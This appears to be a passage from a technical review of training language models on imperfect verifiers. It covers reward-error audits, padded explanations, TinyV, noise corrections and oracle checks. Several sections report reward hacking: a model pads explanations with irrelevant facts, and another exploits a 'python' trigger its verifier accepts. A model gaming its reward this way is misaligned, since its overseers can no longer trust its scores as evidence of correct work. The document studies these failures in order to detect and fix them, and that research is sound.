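| Sufficiency | ignores irrelevant facts if the cited facts settle the decision | 0.208 |
| Recall only | leaves out precision | 0.132 |
| Noise | misreads whether each feature is cited, at rates of 5%, 15% and 30% | 0.043, 0.143, 0.308 |
| Coarse categories | can't tell related features apart | 0.030 or 0.048, depending on the grouping |
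| Outdated rules | scores against a rule set with one rule missing | 0.023 to 0.042 |
| Model judge | uses a language model to list the cited features | 0.090 |

The judge's figure comes from a second audit, which used rule sets like those in training and took place after the first training runs.

### Four patterns in training

The researchers first taught Qwen3-4B to write explanations by imitation, which gave it a true score of 0.731. They then trained a copy on each reward for 150 steps, comparing eight explanations of the same decision at each step. The scores below are for 96 requests under four rule sets that the model had not trained on. Where two figures are given, they come from two runs.

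| Training reward | True score after training | Steps with no signal | Facts cited, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0.838, 0.905 | 11, 24 | 5.3 to 3.9, 4.0 to 3.8 |
| Sufficiency | 0.667, 0.639 | 68, 51 | 6.0 to 7.5, 5.1 to 8.6 |
| Recall only | 0.692 | 75 | 6.1 to 7.4 |
| Decision only | 0.714 | 137 | 6.2 to 4.6 |
| Noise, 5% | 0.821 | 0 | 4.7 to 3.8 |
| Noise, 15% | 0.678, 0.648 | 0, 0 | 5.8 to 4.3, 3.9 to 4.5 |
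| Noise, 30% | 0.641 | 0 | 5.1 to 4.5 |
| Coarse categories | 0.844, 0.806 | 9, 12 | 6.2 to 4.2, 4.0 to 5.4 |
| Outdated rules | 0.875, 0.840 | 16, 4 | 5.0 to 3.3, 4.1 to 4.5 |
| Model judge | 0.865 | 26 | 5.3 to 4.2 |

The exact reward raised the true score to a mean of 0.871.

In the first sufficiency run, the model padded its explanations with facts that didn't matter. The explanations earned an average of 0.940 from the sufficiency reward while their true score fell to 0.667. Moya and colleagues predict that this can happen when a verifier accepts every correct output and some wrong ones. One late explanation cited eight facts when only three mattered. It scored 1 for sufficiency, but its true score was 0.55. The recall-only reward also led to padding. Explanations in the sufficiency runs got slightly shorter even as they cited more facts, so a check on length would have missed the problem.

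Irrelevant facts can look like reasons for a decision. A companion study, *Procedure without Judgment* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026), gives the example of an e-mail that the rules blocked because it would have sent login credentials to a public website. The sender also had two previous violations, had not logged in and was sending personal data, but none of this affected the decision.

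The decision-only reward gave almost no training signal, because the prompt already states the decision and nearly every explanation names it correctly. In 137 of 150 steps, all eight explanations earned the same score, which made their advantages zero. The true score fell from 0.731 to 0.714, a change small enough to be chance.

Noise at 5% did little damage. At 15%, at least one of the ten features is misread in about 80% of explanations, and the two runs at that rate ended below the model's starting score. The researchers call this effect "dilution", which suggests slower learning, but slower learning alone would not make a model worse. The optimiser settings also mattered. With a higher learning rate, smaller groups and no limit on the size of updates, the score fell to 0.083 in a run at 15% noise, and to 0.401 in one run even with the exact reward.

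Neither the outdated-rules reward nor the coarse reward clearly harmed training. The outdated-rules reward can be wrong both when it accepts an explanation and when it rejects one, but the models trained on it did about as well as those trained on the exact reward. Although its scores were far too low, averaging 0.619 late in the first run when the true score was 0.875, it usually ranked explanations in the right order, and the comparison within each group depends mostly on that order. The coarse reward was nearly as good, although its second run lost slightly more than the preset limit for "harmless".

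The model judge also did no measurable harm, unlike the weak judge that Mahmoud and colleagues used in medicine and science. But its task was much narrower, because it only listed the features that an explanation mentioned, and the exact formula handled the rest of the scoring. This result, from a single run, is evidence that a language model can read explanations reliably, but not that it can judge their quality.

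### How well the audit predicts damage

Define damage as the mean true score after exact-reward training minus the true score after training on the degraded reward. Arunkumar V and Gandhudi fitted the formula

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta\, s\, u$$

where s is the selection error and u is the share of steps with any signal. The constant β was 1.81 for optimistic rewards, which score explanations too high on average, and 0.77 for pessimistic ones. For the first sufficiency run, s was 0.209 in the second audit and u was 0.547, so the formula gives 0.207, very close to the actual damage of 0.204. For the decision-only reward it gives 0.071, less than half of the actual 0.158.

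The larger constant means an optimistic reward does about 2.3 times as much damage as a pessimistic one for the same amount of misranking. The suggested reason is that an optimistic reward reinforces a bad habit the model can learn, such as padding, while a pessimistic one mostly wastes good examples. The 95% interval for the ratio runs from 1.7 to 7.3, and the estimate for optimistic rewards is based on only four kinds of reward. The researchers fitted the formula to completed runs, so its close match to those runs is weak evidence that it can predict new ones.

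### What replicated

The team then rebuilt the training program in different software and repeated the experiment under eight configurations, including some with a second small model, Phi-3.5-mini. The sufficiency reward did damage in all ten new comparisons, by more than twice the standard error in seven of them. It led to more citations than the exact reward every time. The outdated-rules and coarse rewards again did little harm, and optimistic rewards again did more damage than pessimistic ones for the same amount of misranking.

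The size of the damage did not replicate, averaging 0.218 in the original runs but ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 in the new ones. The researchers tested several explanations, including the number of trainable parameters and the numerical precision of the weights, and none accounted for the difference. The fitted constants also fell to 0.57 and 0.18, so the audit can help rank rewards by risk but can't predict how much harm they will cause.

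The damage for Phi-3.5-mini rose from 0.017 to 0.087 with longer initial training. The team takes this as evidence that a model must be fairly competent before it can exploit the reward. However, the two estimates are uncertain enough that the increase could be due to chance, and longer initial training made no clear difference for Qwen.

The study's main limits are that its models are small, with at most 4 billion parameters, and that its invented rule sets all come from one family. The team also converted 14 public rule sets into the same form, but models trained on them learned little because the untrained model already scored 0.759.

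When the team tested its earlier models on five of these public rule sets, the padding model had the highest overall score, 0.779, compared with 0.740 and 0.745 for the two models trained on the exact reward. These differences could be chance, but they show a weakness in the measure. Where most features matter, citing nearly all of them reduces precision only a little, so padding barely lowers the score.

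The exact reward also ignores whether an explanation makes sense. It computes exactly which cited facts matter, but it doesn't check whether the sentences about them are true, which a reader of the log would also want. One explanation from the 30% noise run contradicted itself about whether the rules had blocked or allowed the request, and it still had a true score of 0.60.

### When the check is exact and training still fails

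In the companion study, the model wasn't given the rules. It had to find the minimal sufficient reason by submitting altered requests and querying whether a set of facts was sufficient. The checker made no mistakes, but the first reward still led the model to add irrelevant facts because of how it weighted the checker's results. When two facts decided a case, the exact answer scored 1, an answer with two irrelevant facts added scored 0.725, and an answer missing one of the two facts scored 0.425, before a small deduction for altered requests. If the model hadn't determined which facts mattered, it could therefore score higher by including more of them. Over 25 steps, the share of exact answers fell from 58% to 33% while the reward rose slightly.

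Arunkumar and colleagues then gave exactness half the weight and subtracted a penalty for each extra fact, which cut the padded answer's score to 0.325. The new reward did not reliably improve the model. On 64 held-out requests, the share of exact answers rose from 53% to 56%, a difference well within chance. In a second run from another starting model, the share fell to 6%. The reward fell too, so the model was not exploiting it.

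*RAISE* (Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers, 2026) used a different access-control task, in which models write the rules themselves from a plain-language description. The models write in Cedar, a rule language restricted enough for a solver to decide whether a rule set passes each check. Some checks limit the access the rules may grant, while others specify access they must grant.

A rule set earned a reward of 1 if it passed every check and 0 otherwise. After imitation training, Qwen3.5-9B passed every check on 42.93% of 375 test tasks, and reinforcement learning raised this only to 43.47%. For the larger Qwen3.8-27B, reinforcement learning lowered the share from 46.40% to 44.80%. In 39% of the smaller model's groups of attempts and 33% of the larger model's, every attempt failed, so those groups gave no training signal.

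The solver can also identify which check failed and often supply a request that the rules handle wrongly. When every attempt in a group failed, Zhou and colleagues added this information to the prompt for a new set of attempts, then corrected the update because the model would not have these hints when deployed. This raised the results to 46.93% and 48.00%. The gains over imitation training are 15 and 6 tasks, from one run each.

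Here too, the solver only determines exactly whether an answer passes its checks, which may not match the descriptions. An automated system wrote the checks from those descriptions, and people and a language model reviewed only a sample. The same system wrote the checks for the test tasks, so some of the improvement may come from the model learning how that system translates ambiguous descriptions into checks.

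## Finding and repairing reward errors

In the access-control experiments, an oracle scored every explanation with almost no expert time or computing. In most domains each trusted score takes a lot of one or the other, so a practical repair has to work with few of them. The right repair also depends on the kind of error. A method that recovers wrongly rejected answers can also accept wrong ones, and correcting for random errors doesn't fix a flaw in the reward that the model has learned to exploit.

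### Testing the verifier before training

The easiest test is to run the verifier on outputs whose correctness is already known. Correct outputs expose false rejections, and reference answers are a readily available source of them, especially when reworded without changing their meaning. To expose false acceptances, the test also needs wrong outputs, which can be correct outputs with a planted mistake or deliberate cheats. Prepared outputs cover only the mistakes their author thought of, so the test should also include outputs from the model that will be trained.

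Zhang tested the MBPP unit tests in this way. Zhang sampled 16 programs per task from the model before training and ran each one against the original and the extended tests. A task's leak score was the share of programs passing the original tests that failed the extended ones. For example, if eight programs pass the original tests and two of those fail the extended ones, the score is 0.25. Auditing the 250 training tasks takes 4,000 programs and no training.

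The scores predicted fairly well where false acceptances would occur. Across tasks, the rank correlation between the score and the share of rewarded programs that failed the extended tests was 0.80 for the main model, and 0.81 and 0.70 for the other two. On the 77 tasks the audit flagged for the main model, 45.9% of rewarded programs failed the extended tests, compared with 2.1% on the rest.

A few tasks produced most of these apparent false acceptances. Zhang projects that repairing 18 test suites would remove about half of them, but the study did not repair any. Some tasks rank among the worst only because the extended tests reject correct programs, so for those tasks the extended tests need fixing. Anyone who adds tests should first run them on a program known to be correct, since most of the model-written tests in Rajan's repair experiment rejected the reference fix.

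A leak score of zero is weak evidence that a hard task has no leaks, because few programs pass its original tests. If only four of the 16 programs pass them and all four also pass the extended tests, the true leak rate could still be as high as 60%. Programs written during training later revealed leaks in 74 tasks that had seemed to have none, although they barely changed the estimated total.

### A second opinion on rejected answers

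Most errors of rule-based answer checkers are false rejections, so rechecking only the answers they reject makes sense. Xu, Li and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model, TinyV, to do this. It takes the question, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and returns "True" or "False". Larger models labelled its 159,000 training examples, half "True" and half "False". Some examples were real rejections and others were artificial variations on correct answers.

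The recheck matters most early in training, when the rule checker found no correct output for about 50% of prompts and the larger models found none for 35%. On about 15% of prompts, therefore, the model had succeeded but received no reward.

TinyV added 6% to the time per training step. The table shows accuracy after training with the rule checker alone and with TinyV added.

| Test | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-7B, with TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, with TinyV |
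|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH-500 | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad Bench | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |
| Average | 51.8 | 54.5 | 57.2 | 60.0 |

The average gains are 2.6 and 2.8 points, but they depend heavily on HardVerify-Math, whose questions Xu, Li and colleagues chose because the rule checker gets them wrong. Without it, the gains are 0.2 and 1.6 points. The checker had also rejected correct answers to each of the 5,000 training questions, so training on a typical set would probably produce smaller gains. However, the rule checker scored the other three tests, so a model that had learned to give correct answers in unusual forms would have got no credit for them there.

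TinyV can also accept wrong answers. The combined verifier accepts an answer if either part does, so its acceptances are no more reliable than TinyV's. Suppose the rule checker accepts no wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A second model recovers 80% of those correct answers but also accepts 3% of wrong ones. J then rises from 0.90 to 0.95. But if the model being trained is right only 5% of the time, 37% of the answers it is rewarded for are wrong, up from none. J/σ, which sets the strength of the signal under GRPO in large groups, also falls from 4.3 to 3.6.

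That calculation treats the new errors as random, but TinyV is a language model that reads whatever the trained model writes in the answer box, and some text there might cause it to accept a wrong answer. Before using a second verifier, a team should therefore test it on wrong answers, including the empty phrases that other judges have accepted. A variant of TinyV that reasons before judging performed about as well but raised training time from 18.7 to 53.7 hours.

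### Correcting for random errors

If errors are random and their rates are known, a formula can remove their average effect. With a for the false-acceptance rate and c for true correctness (1 or 0), the expected reward is a + Jc, as derived earlier. Solving for c gives the corrected reward:

$$\hat r = \frac{r-a}{J}$$

This is called the backward correction. El Mansouri and colleagues adapt it from 2013 work by Natarajan and colleagues on learning from mislabelled data.

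The earlier verifier accepts 10% of wrong outputs and rejects 30% of correct ones, so J is 0.6. An accepted output now gets a reward of (1 − 0.1) / 0.6 = 1.5, and a rejected one gets (0 − 0.1) / 0.6 = −0.167. A correct output averages 0.7 × 1.5 − 0.3 × 0.167 = 1, and a wrong one averages 0.1 × 1.5 − 0.9 × 0.167 = 0, the same rewards an exact verifier would give.

The correction is right only on average, and individual rewards become noisier as J shrinks. With 40% false acceptances and 50% false rejections, J is 0.1, and the two possible rewards are 6 and −4. A correct output gets each half the time, so its average reward is still 1, but the standard deviation is 5.

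A small J also makes the error rates harder to measure accurately enough. Under the guarantee in El Mansouri and colleagues' paper, estimating J to within 10% of its value with 95% confidence takes about 2,400 correct and 2,400 wrong outputs when J is 0.6, and about 88,000 of each when J is 0.1.

Under ordinary GRPO, the formula alone has no effect, because it shifts and rescales every reward by the same amounts and neither change affects GRPO's advantages. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation of the observed rewards with an estimate of what it would be without verifier errors. In the example with J at 0.6 and a model that is right 5% of the time, the corrected rewards have a variance of 0.314. Verifier errors account for 0.267, which leaves 0.0475, the variance of an exact reward. The estimate can be negative when each group has only a few outputs, so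 they set a minimum for it.

In the variant of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation, the formula multiplies every advantage by 1/J. The table shows the GSM8K accuracy of Qwen3-0.6B after training with this variant and artificial random errors in the rewards. Without these errors, accuracy was 74.3%.

| False acceptances | False rejections | J | Uncorrected | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
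| 5% | 15% | 0.8 | 71.1% | 71.8% |
| 10% | 20% | 0.7 | 69.4% | 71.2% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.5 | 65.9% | 70.6% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.3 | 62.2% | 68.3% |
| 40% | 50% | 0.1 | 48.4% | 56.3% |

The correction recovered at most about half of the lost accuracy, but it helped in all 16 comparisons with artificial errors, across five models and two sets of problems. With real reward models and estimated error rates, it improved results by 2.3 to 6.7 points on GSM8K and by 0.1 to 1.5 points on programming problems.

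Results for ordinary GRPO are less certain. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points with two reward models. El Mansouri and colleagues also ran the formula without the new standard deviation. In theory, leaving it out changes nothing, but accuracy fell by 3.7 points with one reward model and rose by 0.8 with the other. They interpret the fall as evidence that both parts are needed. By their own theory, it looks more like ordinary variation between runs, and because it is larger than the gains from the full correction, those gains may be ordinary variation too.

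It is also unclear how much of the benefit comes from correcting errors. Multiplying every advantage by 1/J is equivalent to raising the learning rate and weakening the penalty for moving away from the reference copy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, also recovered performance lost to random errors, and Egashira and colleagues describe their correction as effectively a change in learning rate. A good control would be an uncorrected run with the learning rate and penalty retuned.

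The method fails when errors aren't random. Every accepted output gets the same corrected reward, whether it is a correct answer or a learned trick. Using a single pair of error rates also hides differences between prompts. In the earlier example of wrong reference answers, J averaged 0.84 but was −0.57 on the affected prompts. Dividing by 0.84 would strengthen the push towards those mistakes by about 19%. This may partly explain why such corrections did not reliably help in Zhu and Kang's experiments.

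### Alternating with an oracle

Correcting exploitable false acceptances requires information that the verifier doesn't have. The simplest way to supply it is to use an oracle for some of the training steps. In Egashira and colleagues' arithmetic experiments, where the faulty verifier had caused a plateau, using the oracle once every 10 steps mostly restored normal learning, though more slowly. Where the faulty verifier had caused a collapse, the same schedule only slightly delayed it, and preventing it required using the oracle every second step.

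In most cases the model kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct arithmetic. The faulty verifier then accepted everything, so the model learned only from the oracle's steps. In a collapse, before the faulty verifier accepts everything, it rewards a habit that replaces the arithmetic, and occasional oracle steps can't undo the damage fast enough.

At 256 outputs per step, a 500-step run needs 12,800 oracle verdicts if the oracle scores one step in 10, and 64,000 if it scores one in two. This is feasible if the oracle is a slow test suite, but not if it is a panel of physicians. The trigger also survives because the oracle's scores don't depend on it, so if a team later returns to the faulty verifier, the model can still exploit it.

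### Correcting from audited outputs

Moya and colleagues use trusted labels more selectively, by auditing only outputs that the verifier has accepted. Let g be the direction in which training raises acceptance fastest, and h the direction that raises the probability of hacks fastest. Moving against h makes hacks rarer, but it can make correct outputs rarer too, because the same weights produce both. The correction therefore uses only the part of h at right angles to g:

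$$u = -\lambda\left(h - \frac{h\cdot g}{\lVert g\rVert^2}\,g\right)$$

Here λ sets the strength of the correction. Because u is at right angles to g, it does not change how fast acceptance grows at that moment. If the verifier rejects no correct outputs, acceptance is the sum of correct outputs and hacks, so any reduction the correction makes in hacks is matched by an equal increase in correct outputs.

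Suppose a model has two parameters, with g = (2, 0) and h = (1.5, 1). Ordinary training raises the probability of hacks at a rate of h · g = 3 and that of correct outputs at a rate of 1. The part of h at right angles to g is (0, 1). With λ = 4, the correction lowers the rate for hacks by 4 and raises the rate for correct outputs by 4, so hacks fall at a rate of 1 and correct outputs rise at a rate of 5. Acceptance grows at a rate of 4 with or without the correction. If λ were below 3, hacks would still increase.

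The correction needs labels for only a sample of outputs. If an audit checks a random quarter of the accepted outputs, the correction counts each hack found four times, so the update points in the right direction on average. Auditing a smaller share requires larger weights, and a few unlucky samples can then point the update in the wrong direction.

The digit-replacement experiment gives the clearest result. After ordinary GRPO, the model was correct on 2.2% of test prompts. With the correction, it was correct on 97.2% when every accepted answer was audited and on 95.2% when a quarter were. The 95.2% result matters more because, if rejections are sound, auditing every accepted answer already gives an exact reward, which a team could train on directly.

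The task favours the method because nearly all the hacks were of one kind, copying the hint. Labels on a few copied hints are therefore very informative about the others, whereas unrelated errors would probably need many more audits. The theorem behind the correction also assumes accurate labels and audits that cover every hack the model can produce.

### Replacing or strengthening the verifier

A better verifier removes the error at its source. The stricter check on the train puzzles did this, as did the stronger medical judge, at least in part. But higher accuracy on a fixed set of answers does not guarantee that training will produce a better model. Egashira and colleagues report that, in training experiments by Huang, Zeng and colleagues, model-based verifiers were more accurate than rules on existing answers but were easier to hack and produced worse models. A replacement judge should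 therefore be tested against deliberate attacks as well as for accuracy.

Strong models can find a weaker model's mistakes by reading its code. Zhang asked GPT-5.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro to judge a small model's programs, all of which had passed the original MBPP tests, without running the code. Given one buggy program and one good one, GPT-5.6 rated the buggy one as worse about 96% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

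The judges did much worse on programs from strong models. DeepSeek-V4-Pro identified its own buggy programs only 62% of the time, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro 64%. When each judged the other's programs, the figures stayed between 59% and 64%, which suggests that the mistakes were hard to see regardless of which model made them. The test covered two such models and one set of short tasks, but it still gives a reason to prefer running the code or asking an expert when the model in training is about as strong as its judge.

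### Why better verifiers often bring small gains

Replacing the leaky MBPP tests with extended ones barely changed held-out accuracy. Such gains can be small for several reasons. Two verifiers that agree on most outputs produce nearly the same updates, as in the text-to-SQL experiment. Random errors mostly just slow learning as long as J is positive. When a group contains both correct programs and wrong ones that pass, training still favours the correct programs over those the tests reject.

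An average can also hide a gain on the affected tasks. In Zhang's main experiment, models trained on the extended tests scored 1.60 points higher on the 47 held-out tasks with a leak score above zero, and 0.03 points higher on the other 81. However, the difference on the leaky tasks depended on a few of them, and with a second model, training on the extended tests led to scores 1.39 points lower on those tasks.

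Repairing a verifier can improve training results greatly when the model could exploit a weakness in the old one, as with the arithmetic verifier that accepted anything containing "python". The increase in a verifier's accuracy therefore does not reliably predict how much training results will improve.

### Tracking true correctness during training

A team can't tell from the training record which accepted outputs are wrong, so it needs an independent measure to compare with the reward. At regular intervals, an expert or a stricter check scores the model's answers to a fixed set of prompts. If the reward keeps rising while this score stalls or falls, the team can stop training and return to an earlier version of the model.

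The prompts should come from outside the training set. In Zhang's runs, almost none of the extra reward from the leaky tests carried over to new tasks. The checks must also be frequent. In the near-miss arithmetic runs, a first check at step 100 would have been too late, because the verifier was already accepting almost every wrong answer by then. With 200 answers and a true score near 50%, the 95% margin is about ±7 points. That is precise enough to detect a collapse but not a slow decline, although using the same prompts each time reduces the noise.

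Another useful number is the share of groups in which every accepted output is wrong, because those groups push the model only towards mistakes. This share did not grow in Zhang's main experiment; an increase would have suggested that the model was learning to exploit the tests. Sampling the untrained model on the same prompts helps to show whether training created a mistake or rewarded one the model already made.

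### A worked audit of 400 outputs

Suppose a model writes 10,000 outputs on a hard task, and the verifier accepts 1,000 and rejects 9,000. Experts label a random 200 from each group without seeing the verdicts. They find 30 wrong outputs in the accepted sample and 8 correct outputs in the rejected sample.

It would be a mistake to pool the 400 labels. That would give a false-acceptance rate of 30 / 222 = 13.5% and a false-rejection rate of 8 / 178 = 4.5%. But half the sample comes from accepted outputs, which are only a tenth of what the model writes. Each result needs to be weighted by the size of its group:

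| Verdict | Share of all outputs | Correct in sample | Wrong in sample | Correct, as share of all outputs | Wrong, as share of all outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 10% | 170 | 30 | 8.5% | 1.5% |
| Rejected | 90% | 8 | 192 | 3.6% | 86.4% |

The model is therefore right 8.5 + 3.6 = 12.1% of the time. The error rates are

$$a = \frac{1.5}{1.5+86.4} = 1.7\%, \qquad b = \frac{3.6}{8.5+3.6} = 29.8\%$$

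and J is 1 − 0.017 − 0.298 = 0.685. The pooled figures had suggested that false acceptances were the more common error, when in fact the verifier rejects nearly a third of correct outputs.

The estimate of b is rough because it depends on only eight outputs. The 95% interval for the share of rejected outputs that are correct is about 2% to 7.7%, which puts b between 18% and 45%. The corresponding range for a is only 1.2% to 2.3%, so further labels should go mostly to rejected outputs.

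These intervals assume that the labelled outputs are independent, but outputs for the same prompt often contain the same mistake. In Zhang's audit of rewarded programs, the 95% interval for the proportion with confirmed bugs would be about 4 percentage points wide if the programs were independent, but it is 24 points wide after accounting for programs that share a task. Spreading the sample over many prompts reduces this problem.

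The experts should then count the errors and read them. If most of the eight rejected correct outputs use a notation the checker can't parse, a new rule or a second opinion may fix them. If most of the 30 accepted wrong outputs share a phrase or a shortcut, the model may already be learning to exploit it, and the verifier needs repair before training continues, even though its false-acceptance rate is below 2%.
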